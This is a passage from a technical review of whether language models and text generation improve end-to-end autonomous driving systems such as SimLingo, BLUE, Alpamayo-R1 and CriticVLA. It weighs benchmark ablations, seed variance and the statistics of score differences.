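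Extra training labels are an easily overlooked explanation for differences between systems. Besides driving, TransFuser++ learns to predict object positions, a map, and each pixel's category and depth, while SimLingo learns to produce text. Hamdan and colleagues added a label that contains no words and only marks the parts of the image that the car is about to drive through. It raised the score by about four points in a single training run. If text labels improve a driver, they may do so by directing its attention to the right part of the road, which a label without words might do as well.

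Larger encoders did not always score higher in Hamdan and colleagues' tests. One with about a billion parameters scored 73.2, while a similar encoder a third of its size scored 74.3. They also list image resolution among the differences that make it unfair to compare drivers trained on different experts' data, but they did not measure the effect of resolution.

### When the controller does the driving

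Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides a model's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that when this override was turned off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of VAD, a similar camera-based driver, stayed at about 52. The override can cancel a good swerve around an obstacle, but for UniAD it mostly compensated for bad steering.

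The same researchers tested a dummy driver that ignored its sensors, kept to 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.6 on these routes, within five points of UniAD and VAD under the default rules. SimLingo leads UniAD by almost 40 points on the full benchmark, but it doesn't use the default controller, so the comparison is partly between controllers.

A second problem was the distance to the next route point, which was typically about 5 metres in UniAD's training data but about 65 metres in the test. Supplying points at roughly the training distance raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. Developers who record their own data and write their own test code for a new system may avoid this mismatch, and part of the system's higher score would then come from better-matched inputs.

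Drivers with a language model can also differ greatly from one another. *Comfortably Stuck* corrected several errors in Bench2Drive's comfort measure and applied the new version to eight drivers. ORION had the smoothest ride and SimLingo the roughest, though both contain a language model. The researchers attributed this difference to the part of each system that turns the language model's output into a trajectory.

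### Three meanings of "the effect of language"

SimLingo-BASE has no language model, but language still shaped it. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet. Training pushed the numbers that CLIP computes for an image close to those for its own caption and away from those for other captions. This made the encoder good at picking out things that people mention in captions, including many that matter on a road.

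Renz and colleagues tested how much this encoder contributed by entering three versions of SimLingo-BASE in Leaderboard 2.0:

| Image encoder | DS |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.87 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet | 2.71 |
| Same type of encoder as CLIP's, trained from scratch | 0.45 |

The CLIP version's lead is much larger than the spread between its three identical submissions, so it is probably not due to chance. Pretraining clearly helped, because all three versions had the same training budget for driving. But the test doesn't show that captions helped. The encoder trained from scratch wasn't trained on any internet images, captioned or not, and ResNet-34 is far smaller than CLIP's encoder. A test that isolates the effect of captions would compare two encoders of the same size, pretrained on the same images, one with captions and one without.

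A high score also doesn't require CLIP. TFv6 with a ResNet-34 and cameras alone scores 91.6 on Bench2Drive, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo-BASE with CLIP. An encoder that performed badly in one system can therefore work well in another. TFv6 has a wider view and different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that ResNet-34 is the better encoder.

"The effect of language" can therefore refer to at least three things:

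- **Pretraining:** the text that an image encoder or language model learned from before it saw any driving data. SimLingo-BASE has this in its encoder, and SimLingo has it in both its encoder and its language model.
- **Training labels:** the commentary and answers that a driver learns to produce while it learns to drive. These could improve its driving even if it never produces any text in the car.
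- **Run time:** the text that the model reads or writes while driving.

An experiment on one of these says little about the others.

A system's name can also easily lead readers to credit language models for its results by mistake. Renz and colleagues originally called SimLingo-BASE, which won on Leaderboard 2.0, "CarLLaVA" after the vision-language model LLaVA, the source of its image encoder. But its planning network, a small transformer with a design borrowed from a language model, started from random weights and had never learned from text. Hamdan and colleagues accordingly attribute most of the improvement to the image encoder's pretraining.

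### How much of a gap could be chance

Two drivers that differ only in language will still get different scores by chance. Part of this variation comes from training, because the same design trained with another seed drives slightly differently. SimLingo's success rate had a standard deviation of 2.1 points over three training seeds. On Longest6 v2, which has only 36 routes, one version of TFv6 scored 52 with a standard deviation of 7.

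The simulator also adds variation, since the same trained model can pass a route once and fail it the next time. *Comfortably Stuck* reran the released versions of several drivers on all 220 routes. SimLingo passed 71.2 percent, compared with a published average of 67.3, and ORION passed 51.1 percent, compared with 54.6. SimLingo's driving score was 2.6 points higher than published, a difference three times its lead over TransFuser++. Some of that difference may be because the released model was one of the better ones from the three training seeds.

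The test software can also add noise to the scores. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a modified version of Bench2Drive with a shorter time limit and cleaner rules for ending a route. Scores under the modified rules had much lower standard deviations than scores under the official ones.

Finally, the result depends on which routes are in the test. If the routes are a random sample of all the routes that the designers could have chosen, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* routes is

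SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a driver passes 67 percent of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 220), or about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 61 to 73 percent. HiP-AD passed 57 percent of Fail2Drive's 100 altered routes, so its standard error is about 5 points and its interval runs from 47 to 67 percent. The standard error for Bench2Drive is probably somewhat smaller than this formula gives, because the designers chose five routes for every scenario type instead of drawing all 220 at random.

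The difference between two drivers' scores is even more uncertain. If each score has a standard error of 3.2 points and the drivers are tested on separate sets of routes, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or 4.5 points. A lead of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance.

### Paired routes and repeated runs

Testers can do much better by running both drivers on the same routes and comparing them route by route. Routes that both pass or both fail then tell them nothing about which driver is better, and only the disagreements count. If only driver A passes *b* routes and only driver B passes *c*, the standard error of the difference is

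SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose driver A passes 154 of 220 routes and driver B passes 143 of the same routes, a lead of 5 points for A. If we treat the results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the lead is only weak evidence that A is better. But if the drivers' results differ on only 25 routes, with A passing 18 of them and B passing the other 7, the paired standard error is √(25 − 11² / 220) / 220, or 2.2 points. The same lead is then fairly good evidence that A is better on routes of this kind.

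Most papers publish only averages, so readers can't do this calculation. In Fail2Drive, for instance, TransFuser++ passed 61 percent of the altered routes and SimLingo passed 55 percent. Without route-by-route results, readers can't rule out a standard error as high as 7 points for that 6-point difference.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise that comes from the simulator. Suppose a driver has an even chance of passing each of 44 routes out of 220, and always passes or always fails each of the other 176. Its success rate will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(44 × 0.25) / 220, or 1.5 percentage points. Averaging four runs halves that to 0.75.

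Repeating the same routes makes the results on those routes more precise, but it doesn't make up for having few of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every driver with three simulation seeds, but on only 100 pairs of routes. They also used one trained model per driver, so their averages don't capture the variation between training seeds.

Repeating every Bench2Drive route with and without generated text, as *BLUE* did in its analysis of SimLingo, took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Small teams may have to choose between more training seeds and more runs of one model. More runs are enough to test the effect of generating text at run time, because both versions share the same weights. Testing the effect of text labels requires several training seeds, because each version must be trained separately.

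### What drivers without a language model achieve

BevAD's results show how much training data alone can change a driving system's score. Trained on the same routes as SimLingo, BevAD passed 55 percent of Bench2Drive. Trained on 8,000 more scenarios, it passed 73 percent. SimLingo, which uses language, has a published score of 67 percent, so whether it scores higher than BevAD depends on how much data BevAD was trained on. With the larger dataset, BevAD also made way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it had failed to do before.

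TFv6's results come more from careful design. With the same amount of data, Nguyen and colleagues raised the driving score from 83.6 to 89.3 in three steps: they used the more limited expert, removed a small network layer that let the next route point dominate the plan, and gave the model three route points. With 73 hours of driving data (up from 40), more sensors and other adjustments, the score reached 95.2. Extra sensors mattered more on long routes, and adding LiDAR to the cameras raised the Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 52.

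BridgeDrive also scored higher with newer data. *BridgeGuard* lists it at 88.0 when trained on PDM-Lite's drives, and BridgeDrive's published score with the LEAD expert's drives is 96.3. The two versions may differ in more than their data, so the change of expert may not explain the whole gain.

These results show that a driver can score well on Bench2Drive without a language model. They don't show whether a language model would improve TFv6 or BevAD, which would require testing the same driver with and without one. BevAD also isn't entirely free of language, because its image encoder, RADIO, learned to reproduce the outputs of several older encoders, including ones trained on captions.

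Systems that score well on familiar hazards can also do poorly elsewhere, where general knowledge might help. When Nguyen and colleagues kept all data from Town 13 out of TFv6's training, its score on the long routes there fell from 14.7 to 4.0, even after an adjustment that makes the infraction penalty fairer to cars that drive further. BevAD ran a red light in 19 percent of its failed runs, in one case after waiting for pedestrians to cross. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had learned the wrong cue for when to go. They suggest that knowledge from a vision-language model might help, but they have not tested this.

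### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

In 2024, Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues, including Renz, published a guide to *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, because they considered methodological errors widespread in the field and wanted reviewers to be able to spot them. For a claim about language, the minimum is a comparison between two versions of one driver that have the same:

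- expert, recorded drives and amount of training
- sensors, image resolution and route input
- image encoder, with the same pretraining
- output format and controller
- test routes, time limits and scoring rules

Testers need to use some judgment about the controller because, as TCP-traj showed, a controller tuned for one style of driving can make another perform worse. If adding language makes a car drive faster, testers should put equal effort into tuning the controller for the versions with and without language.

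The version without language also needs a suitable substitute for what it loses. To test the effect of a language model's pretraining, researchers can compare the model with the same network started from random weights, which keeps the size constant. To test the effect of text labels, they can give the other version just as much training without the text. *MOVER*, which adds a non-language component to BridgeDrive, includes a control of this kind. It gave the original planner matched further training, and that planner scored 95.6, compared with 96.5 for the planner with the new component.

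Both versions need at least three training seeds, and three may not be enough. MOVER's component beat its simpler version with all three seeds, but the 95 percent interval for the average gain of 0.6 points runs from −0.47 to 1.67. With only three pairs of runs, the average gain must be about two and a half times the standard deviation of the gains for the interval to exclude zero.

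## Training and running the same driver with and without language

SimLingo plans without first writing commentary when the prompt is "Predict the waypoints". Comparing its driving with and without the commentary shows what the text contributes at run time. Researchers have to retrain the model without the language tasks to find out what it gained from learning to write commentary.

### Removing language tasks from training

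Renz and colleagues trained and ran the same driver, SimLingo, with and without language. Its full training includes three language tasks: writing commentary, answering questions about the scene, and following instructions. For the instruction task, they took recorded moments and simulated other things the car could have done, such as speeding up or driving into a traffic cone, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. They then paired each simulated trajectory with a matching instruction and added it to the training data.

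They trained the model on four mixtures of these tasks, with three seeds for each, and tested it on Bench2Drive. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

| Language tasks in training | DS | SR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.67 ± 1.52 | 64.70 ± 3.22 |
| Commentary | 84.55 ± 0.42 | 65.00 ± 0.64 |
| Commentary and questions | 84.41 ± 1.38 | 64.85 ± 2.24 |
| Commentary, questions and instruction-action pairs | 85.07 ± 0.95 | 67.27 ± 2.11 |

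Commentary and questions made no visible difference to the driving, even though the model had learned both tasks. A GPT-4 judge gave SimLingo's commentary 79 points out of 100, compared with 15 for the same backbone before any driving training.

The mixture with instruction-action pairs scored highest, and Renz and colleagues conclude that these pairs slightly improve driving, but the evidence is thin. The lead over the version without language tasks is 2.6 points of success rate, with a standard error of √(2.11²/3 + 3.22²/3), or 2.2 points. The pairs add new trajectories as well as new sentences, so even a real gain might come from training on more varied driving.

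The full model also writes commentary by default at run time, while the model trained without language tasks never learned to. When Renz and colleagues turned off the commentary, the full model scored 84.41 with a success rate of 64.84 percent, compared with 84.67 and 64.70 percent for the model trained without language tasks. So when neither model wrote text, training on all the language tasks, including the instructions, had no measurable effect on driving.

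With three seeds per version, a difference in success rate would have to be about 6 points to be statistically significant, so a smaller benefit or harm could have gone undetected. All four versions also started from the same pretrained vision-language model and were tested on familiar kinds of hazard. The experiment therefore can't rule out that pretraining helps, or that commentary helps in unfamiliar scenes.

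*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes an earlier training experiment with a similar result. The researchers built a set of driving examples with written reasoning and trained models with and without the reasoning, the camera images, and background information supplied as text. The models could still plan well without the reasoning, but they planned worse without the background information. The researchers proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a cause of it.

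However, models could also still plan well without the images. If a model can do well on a test without seeing the road, reasoning about the road can improve its score only a little.

### Replacing the pretrained language model with random weights

An older experiment, *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023), did test pretraining. Its driver is built around a language model with seven billion parameters. A separate network processes the camera images and LiDAR scans, and small trainable adapters convert the results into a form the language model can use. The language model also takes navigation instructions in English, and another adapter turns its output into waypoints.

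Shao and colleagues tested five pretrained language models and one with random weights. On their LangAuto benchmark, the pretrained models got driving scores of 31.3 to 36.2, while the one with random weights got 10.7. This gap was much larger than the variation between runs, and the model with random weights also did worst on shorter routes.

With a randomly initialized language model, LMDrive completed only 16 percent of the average route, compared with 37 to 47 percent with pretrained models. This shows that LMDrive needed a pretrained language model, but not that driving in general requires one. The random model had to learn English from driving data alone, and LangAuto ends a route when the car strays too far from the one described in the instructions, so part of the failure may come from not understanding directions. The random model also committed more serious or more frequent infractions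 over the shorter distance it covered, so its driving was worse too.

The language model's size is another problem with the comparison. Shao and colleagues normally keep the language model's weights fixed and train only the parts around it. If they did the same with the random model, the adapters had to work through a huge untrained network. If they trained it instead, they had to train seven billion weights from scratch on about 64,000 short driving clips. A small planner doesn't have this problem. SimLingo-BASE's 50-million-parameter planning network also started from random weights, and SimLingo-BASE drives about as well as SimLingo.

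Pretraining the vision network without language mattered almost as much in LMDrive. Shao and colleagues normally train this network on tasks such as detecting objects and recognising traffic lights before they connect it to the language model. Without that stage, the driving score fell from 36.2 to 16.9.

### Turning the text off while the car drives

In tests by Renz and colleagues, SimLingo's success rate was 67.3 percent when it wrote commentary at run time and 64.8 percent when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest that a model may need data and training designed specifically for reasoning before it benefits from writing commentary.

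In June 2026, a team at Bosch published a much larger test of the same question in *BLUE*. The team ran the released SimLingo model repeatedly on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, both with and without having it write text. Writing text helped on 14.5 percent of routes, hurt on 23.6 percent and made no clear difference on 61.8 percent.

Overall, SimLingo succeeded on 66.9 percent of routes when it wrote text on nearly every frame and on 69.6 percent when it never did. This gap is about as large as the one Renz and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction. They averaged over three trained models, while the Bosch team tested one, so text could help some trained versions of SimLingo and hurt others. Chance could also explain both gaps. When other researchers reran the released model for *Comfortably Stuck*, it succeeded on 71.2 percent of the routes, presumably in its default mode with text.

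The Bosch team used two rules to sort the routes. Under the simpler rule, text helps if it raises the success rate on a route by more than 10 percentage points and hurts if it lowers the rate by more than 10. The other rule, a sign test, pairs every run with text with every run without, keeps the pairs in which only one run succeeded, and calculates how likely such a lopsided result would be if driving with and without text worked equally well. The two rules gave nearly identical results, which the team presents as evidence that the sorting is robust.

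Both rules are lenient. Suppose SimLingo drives a route five times in each mode and succeeds three times with text and twice without. The gap is 20 points, so the text counts as helpful under the simple rule. Of the 25 possible pairs, only the run with text succeeded in nine, and only the run without text succeeded in four. If each of those 13 pairs were a fair coin toss, the probability of nine or more favouring text would be 0.13. That is below the team's cut-off of 0.15, so the text also counts as helpful under the sign test. But the 25 pairs come from only ten runs, so they are not independent, and three successes against two is no real evidence of a difference.

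Chance alone could therefore put many routes in the "helped" and "hurt" groups. If SimLingo had a 50 percent chance of passing a route in each mode, five runs per mode would give different numbers of passes 75 percent of the time. If half of Bench2Drive's routes were like this, about 38 percent of all routes would fall into one group or the other even if text had no effect, which is the share the Bosch team found. SimLingo's results on most routes are probably more consistent than a coin toss, so some of the effects are likely to be real, but 14.5 and 23.6 percent are probably too high.

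The imbalance between the groups is more informative. Commentary hurt on 52 routes and helped on 32. If it had no overall effect, the routes should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that commentary makes this model slightly worse on Bench2Drive.

The team repeated the analysis with versions of SimLingo that it had retrained to write shorter commentary or commentary in Chinese. Again, most routes showed no clear effect, and text hurt driving on at least as many routes as it helped. The team interprets the similar proportions as a general pattern, but one would also expect them if chance variation affected every version equally.

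The same problem inflates the team's estimate of what perfect use of text could achieve. For each route, the team counted only the results of the mode that had done better, a method it calls an oracle. This gave a success rate of 78.4 percent. The team considers this estimate conservative because switching modes within a route might do better.

But choosing the better result after the fact raises the score even when the modes are identical. If each mode succeeds 70 percent of the time and the oracle keeps the better of one run from each, it fails only when both runs fail, so its success rate is 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. Averaging more runs before choosing reduces this inflation, but with five runs per mode and a 70 percent chance of success on every route, the oracle would still score about 81 percent. The 78.4 percent is therefore weak evidence that choosing between the modes would help much.

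### A gate that decides when to write

The Bosch team then built BLUE, which chooses between the modes before the result is known. It adds a small network, called a gate, to SimLingo and leaves SimLingo's own weights unchanged. On every frame, SimLingo first processes the image and the prompt. The gate then takes the 896 numbers that the language model's last layer has computed by the end of the prompt, just before SimLingo generates the first word or the waypoints, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.66, SimLingo writes commentary before planning. Otherwise, it plans immediately.

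To train the gate, the team ran SimLingo on about 400 of its training routes, five times with text and five times without. They labelled a route as one where text helps if the success rate was more than 10 points higher with text. On those routes, they also marked the places where the car's speed, path or infractions differed most between the two modes. The gate, which has about 110,000 parameters, learned from both kinds of label, and neither required human labelling.

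The next table compares the gate with simpler ways of deciding when to write, all on Bench2Drive.

| When SimLingo writes text | Frames with text (%) | SR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | about 100 | 66.9 |
| Never | 0 | 69.6 |
| At random | 80 | 67.4 |
| At random | 50 | 71.0 |
| At random | 20 | 70.0 |
| When the car is above a set speed | 30 | 71.8 |
| When a gate trained on route complexity predicts a complex route | 17 | 71.4 |
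| When BLUE's gate predicts that text will help | 21 | 76.2 |

The gate passed about 15 more of the 220 routes than SimLingo did without any text. It also did much better than writing text on a similar share of frames chosen at random, so the benefit doesn't come simply from writing less. This is better evidence than the sorted routes that the effect of text is partly real and predictable, because the gate could not have learned anything useful from training labels that were pure noise.

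The exact threshold of 0.66 matters little, because thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8 all gave good results. The weakest of four gate designs also still reached 74.6 percent. The team justifies 0.66 by dividing the gate's range into three equal parts for harmful, neutral and helpful text, which is odd because the gate was trained on only two labels.

The improvement may not have much to do with language. The gate was trained on new data about how SimLingo's own drives had turned out on 400 routes. A useful control would train the same kind of gate to choose between two copies of SimLingo that never write text and differ only in their training seed. If that gate produced as large an improvement, the benefit would come from choosing between two drivers with different weaknesses. Writing text also gives the model extra computation, because each new token requires another run through the network. To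 separate the effect of that computation from the effect of the words' meaning, researchers could have the model generate meaningless tokens instead.

The gate's benefit also varied by skill. It raised success by about 12 points over the original SimLingo on overtaking and emergency braking. Success on giving way stayed at 50 percent, where the lack of a rear camera limits both systems.

BLUE scored four points higher than SimLingo on Fail2Drive's altered routes, but the published comparison doesn't include SimLingo without text. Some of the gain could therefore come from skipping harmful commentary rather than from writing at the right moments. The same applies to BLUE's higher score on Longest6 v2.

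### Does text help most in complex scenes?

The Bosch team tested the common argument that a driver should reason in difficult situations and react quickly in easy ones. It gave each training route a complexity score based on the number of events, the weather and darkness, the density of traffic flows, and encounters with oncoming vehicles, then trained a gate of the same design to recognise complex routes and write text there. This gate reached 71.0 or 71.4 percent, depending on how often it wrote, about the same as writing text at random half the time.

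This result counts against the simple version of the argument, at least for SimLingo. However, the complexity score doesn't measure novelty. A foggy junction with heavy traffic is complex, but SimLingo may have trained on many similar scenes, and its commentary may add nothing useful there. An animal on an empty road in clear weather would score as simple, although general knowledge might matter more there than at the junction. The result is therefore weak evidence about edge cases in the sense of situations missing from the training data.

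The team also tested its gate on real images with NAVSIM, using ReCogDrive, which combines a vision-language model with a separate planner. ReCogDrive scored 84.1 with text, 86.0 without it and 87.0 when a gate chose between the two. With text, the language model writes out the trajectory as a series of tokens, but without text it passes its internal state to a planner trained on NAVSIM drives. The planner may be better at producing trajectories, so the 1.9-point difference between the two modes doesn't show that reasoning made the plans worse.

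### Alpamayo-R1 and reasoning in hard cases

SimLingo may be a poor candidate for showing the benefits of reasoning, because its language model is small and learned its commentary from template-generated sentences. NVIDIA designed *Alpamayo-R1* on the premise that reasoning helps only if it names the actual causes of a driving decision. The company's researchers criticise earlier datasets for vague advice, such as to be cautious, for irrelevant causes, such as sunny weather, and for explanations that mention events the driver could not yet have seen. Their own labels, made by people and automatic tools together, link each decision to evidence visible at the time.

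NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that outputs only a trajectory. On challenging cases, the reasoning version planned up to 12 percent more accurately. In closed-loop simulation, using AlpaSim's reconstructions of real drives, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters with other road users. These results are important because they cover difficult situations, where reasoning is supposed to help, and because the model controlled the car in the simulation.

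The comparison does not isolate the effect of the text that the model writes while driving, because the reasoning version also learned from labels that identify which part of the scene explains each decision. Those labels could teach a model to attend to the right pedestrian or traffic light even if it wrote no text in the car. SimLingo's commentary labels had no such effect, but they were much cruder.

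Alpamayo-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning, agreement between the reasoning and the action, and good trajectories. This raised the quality of the reasoning by 45 percent, as judged by another AI model, and its agreement with the action by 37 percent. Those figures measure the text and how well it matches the plan, so they aren't evidence of better driving. Separating the effect of the text from that of the extra training would require giving the trajectory-only version the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a reward for its trajectories alone, and running the trained reasoning model without its text.

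Seo and Joa's AlpaSim test of a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, comes closer to such a run-time comparison. The model passed 252 scenes with its reasoning text and 243 when they hid the text. Training was the same in both cases, so a difference in training data can't explain the drop. But with one run per scene, the nine-scene difference is statistically significant only if the two versions got different results on no more than about 20 scenes.

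Hiding the text may also harm the driving simply because a model that always had reasoning text available during training is not used to planning without it. SimLingo is easier to test fairly, because some of its training examples had no text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory text and found no measurable change in its trajectories, which is some evidence that what the model writes has little effect on its driving.

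Despite these problems, the Alpamayo results are a reason not to generalise from SimLingo. Alpamayo-R1 improved consistently as NVIDIA enlarged it from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimLingo's language model is at the bottom of that range, and a larger one might make better use of text.

### A written critique of the first plan

*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses text to revise a trajectory the model has already planned. The model, CriticVLA, first plans a rough trajectory without writing anything. It then takes that trajectory as an additional input and writes a short critique in a fixed format. The critique marks each of six risks, including a collision, a wrong speed and a red light, as true or false, and recommends changes such as slowing from 1.4 metres per second to a stop. Finally, the model outputs a refined trajectory.

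CriticVLA and SimLingo use the same small backbone and a single front camera. On Bench2Drive, CriticVLA had a driving score of 88.0 and a success rate of 73.3 percent, compared with 85.1 and 67.3 percent for SimLingo. On Longest6 v2, CriticVLA scored 34 and SimLingo scored 22.

The critique came with a lot of extra training. Yang and colleagues collected about 2 million rough trajectories from the first stage and made another 10.9 million by altering the expert's drives, such as by changing the speed, shifting the car sideways or steering it into a collision. For each one, a program worked out the risks and supplied a better trajectory. This training resembles the recovery practice in *RoG-DAgger*, which improved SimLingo's driving on unusual routes without using text in any new way.

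The theory behind CriticVLA does not require text either. Yang and colleagues write *Q*(*A*) for the quality of a trajectory *A*, *Q*\* for the best possible quality, and *C*(*A*) for the refined trajectory. They assume that, on the trajectories used for training, the critic satisfies

*Q*(*C*(*A*)) − *Q*(*A*) ≥ β(*Q*\* − *Q*(*A*))

Here β, estimated at about 0.1, is the share of the remaining gap that the critic is sure to close. If a rough plan has a quality of 70 and the best possible plan has 100, the refined plan has at least 73. The guarantee weakens as the rough plan moves further from the training trajectories, which is why so many were generated. But *C* can be any function that takes a scene and a trajectory and outputs a better trajectory, so a network that never writes a critique could also satisfy the inequality.

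CriticVLA's lead over SimLingo combines the effects of the critique, the extra examples and a second stage of computation. The fairest control would keep the second stage and all 12.9 million examples but refine the rough trajectory without a critique.

*BLUE*, which shares several authors with the CriticVLA paper, compares CriticVLA with and without generated text. By its lenient rule, text helped on 19.5 percent of Bench2Drive routes and hurt on 28.2 percent. A trained gate that skips some of the text raised CriticVLA's success rate from 73.3 to 76.0 percent. These results make it doubtful that the critique written at run time accounts for most of CriticVLA's lead over SimLingo. The extra training is at least as plausible an explanation.

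The gates did not transfer well between the two drivers. SimLingo's gate left CriticVLA's success rate almost unchanged at 73.1 percent, and CriticVLA's gate raised SimLingo's to only 71.6 percent. Whether text helps therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the driving situation. That makes it harder to list the situations in which a car should reason in text.

### Reasoning only when needed

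Other systems learn during training when to reason. AutoVLA uses reinforcement learning to reduce its reasoning in straightforward scenes, and AdaThinkDrive learns separate thinking and non-thinking modes and uses a reward to learn when to use each. The Bosch team argues that such methods rely too much on scene complexity, and its own complexity gate performed poorly. But that gate used a hand-made score for each route, whereas these systems can learn from the reward which scenes benefit from reasoning, so the gate's result is not strong evidence against them.

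Reinforcement learning makes these systems hard to compare with ordinary driving models, because it can improve the planning as well as the decision about when to reason. A more relevant comparison would test the same trained model when it must always reason, when it can never reason, and when it can choose. If the model did best when it could choose, selective reasoning would explain some of its performance.

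Guo and Su present DualDriveVLA as a leading example of using a language model selectively. It pairs a vision-only planner with a vision-language model, which a learned scorer calls in only about 15 percent of scenarios. The system scores 91.0 on NAVSIM, about the same as a version that uses the vision-language model every time, and responds about 1.9 times as fast. This is good evidence that calling the vision-language model selectively can save time without losing accuracy.

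This result is weaker evidence that language helps in the selected scenarios, because the vision-language model is a different planner, not the same planner with text added. A related system, HybridDriveVLA, runs both planners on every frame and uses a scorer to pick the better plan, which raises the score to 92.1. Some of that gain may come from having two plans to choose from. Running two different vision-only planners with the same kind of scorer would show how much.

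Orion-Lite is a vision-only driving model with about 0.1 billion parameters. Its developers trained it using ORION, a driver with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Guo and Su report that Orion-Lite outperforms ORION on Bench2Drive, so a driver can match ORION's performance on familiar hazards without running a language model. Some of Orion-Lite's ability may still come from what ORION learned from text. Testing this would require training the same small network on the same drives without ORION.

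## Adding a language model to a planner that already drives

When a language model only advises a planner that can drive by itself, researchers can estimate the model's contribution by turning it off and running the same planner on the same routes. They can't do this with SimLingo, whose language model also produces the waypoints. Turning off an advisory model often removes other things too, such as a detailed map or the ability to change lanes, so the difference in results may not come from language alone.

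### LeAD and the stuck car

LeAD uses GPT-4o-mini for advice only after its fast end-to-end driver has been stuck for a set time. In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, the software gave the model a description of a two-lane road with a bicycle 2.5 metres ahead, a car 6 metres ahead and a free lane on the right. The model compared the permitted actions for safety, feasibility and waiting time, and chose to move right.

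LeAD scored 71.96 on CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, the predecessor of 2.0, and completed 93.4 percent of the average route. The test had 26 routes in seven towns. TransFuser++ came second among the five systems compared, with 61.6. The language model can't be credited with this lead, because Zhang and colleagues don't give the fast driver's own score on these routes. They did unplug the language model on long routes in three towns:

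| Town | DS without → with | Route completed (%) | Penalty multiplier (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 19.7 → 25.4 | 51 → 65 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| Town 2 | 44.5 → 55.5 | 51 → 79 | 0.88 → 0.65 |
| Town 4 | 71.3 → 74.5 | 85 → 89 | 0.84 → 0.84 |

The full system did better in every town, mainly because the car got further. Zhang and colleagues rank the towns from easiest to hardest in this order and conclude that the language model helps more on harder routes, but their results don't support this. The gain was smallest in Town 4, where both versions also scored highest.

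With the language model, the car got moving again in Town 2, but it committed more serious or more frequent infractions per kilometre than the fast driver alone. If the fast driver had kept committing infractions at the same rate over the longer distance, its multiplier would have been about 0.88^(79/51), or 0.82. With the language model, the multiplier was 0.65.

Something other than the language model may have got the car moving, because removing the model also removed the preset manoeuvres, the more permissive safety controller and the lane information that came from a high-definition map. A simple rule could use all three to move the car into a free neighbouring lane after the same wait, or creep forward if no lane is free. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

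### The same planner in ordinary and unusual scenarios

nuPlan is a closed-loop simulator built from 1,200 hours of real driving in four cities. It has no camera images. The planner receives a map and the positions of objects, so a test in nuPlan isolates planning from perception. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, follows the centre of its lane. It tries out 15 combinations of speed and sideways offset in a short internal simulation and picks the best, but it can't change lanes.

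*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios made by editing nuPlan scenes. The researchers added obstacles such as crashed cars, traffic cones and jaywalkers, or moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes. A planner scores zero on a scenario if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle. PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and 42 on interPlan. The best planner trained on data fell from 73 to 25.

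Hallgarten and colleagues then added a language model to PDM-Closed. Once a second, the model received a description of the scene and chose one of five behaviours: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed carried out that behaviour, updating its plan ten times a second. The language models they tried had no training on driving.

| interPlan scenario | Planner alone | With Llama-7B | With Llama-13B | With GPT-3.5 |
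|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 27 | 36 | 52 |
| Accident site | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Squeezing past a parked car | 74 | 93 | 82 | 25 |
| Overtaking via the oncoming lane | 9 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 81 | 71 | 76 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 48 | 40 | 34 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 80 | 77 | 69 |
| *Overall* | 42 | 53 | 48 | 40 |

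The smallest model helped the planner most, while the planner did slightly worse with GPT-3.5 than with no adviser. GPT-3.5 was the best adviser at construction zones, but it made the planner much worse at getting around parked cars, which the planner usually managed alone. All the advisers often left the car stuck by switching between overtaking and waiting, and their decisions often contradicted their analysis of the scene. These models are several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

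In the 30 lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed alone never reached the target lane and never crashed. With advice from Llama-7B, it reached the lane in 13 scenarios and crashed in 4.

interPlan doesn't settle whether the gains are confined to unusual scenarios, because Hallgarten and colleagues give no score for the advised planner in ordinary ones. PDM-Closed had only 8 points left to gain there and 92 to lose, so that is where bad advice would do the most damage.

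### Better rules instead of a language model

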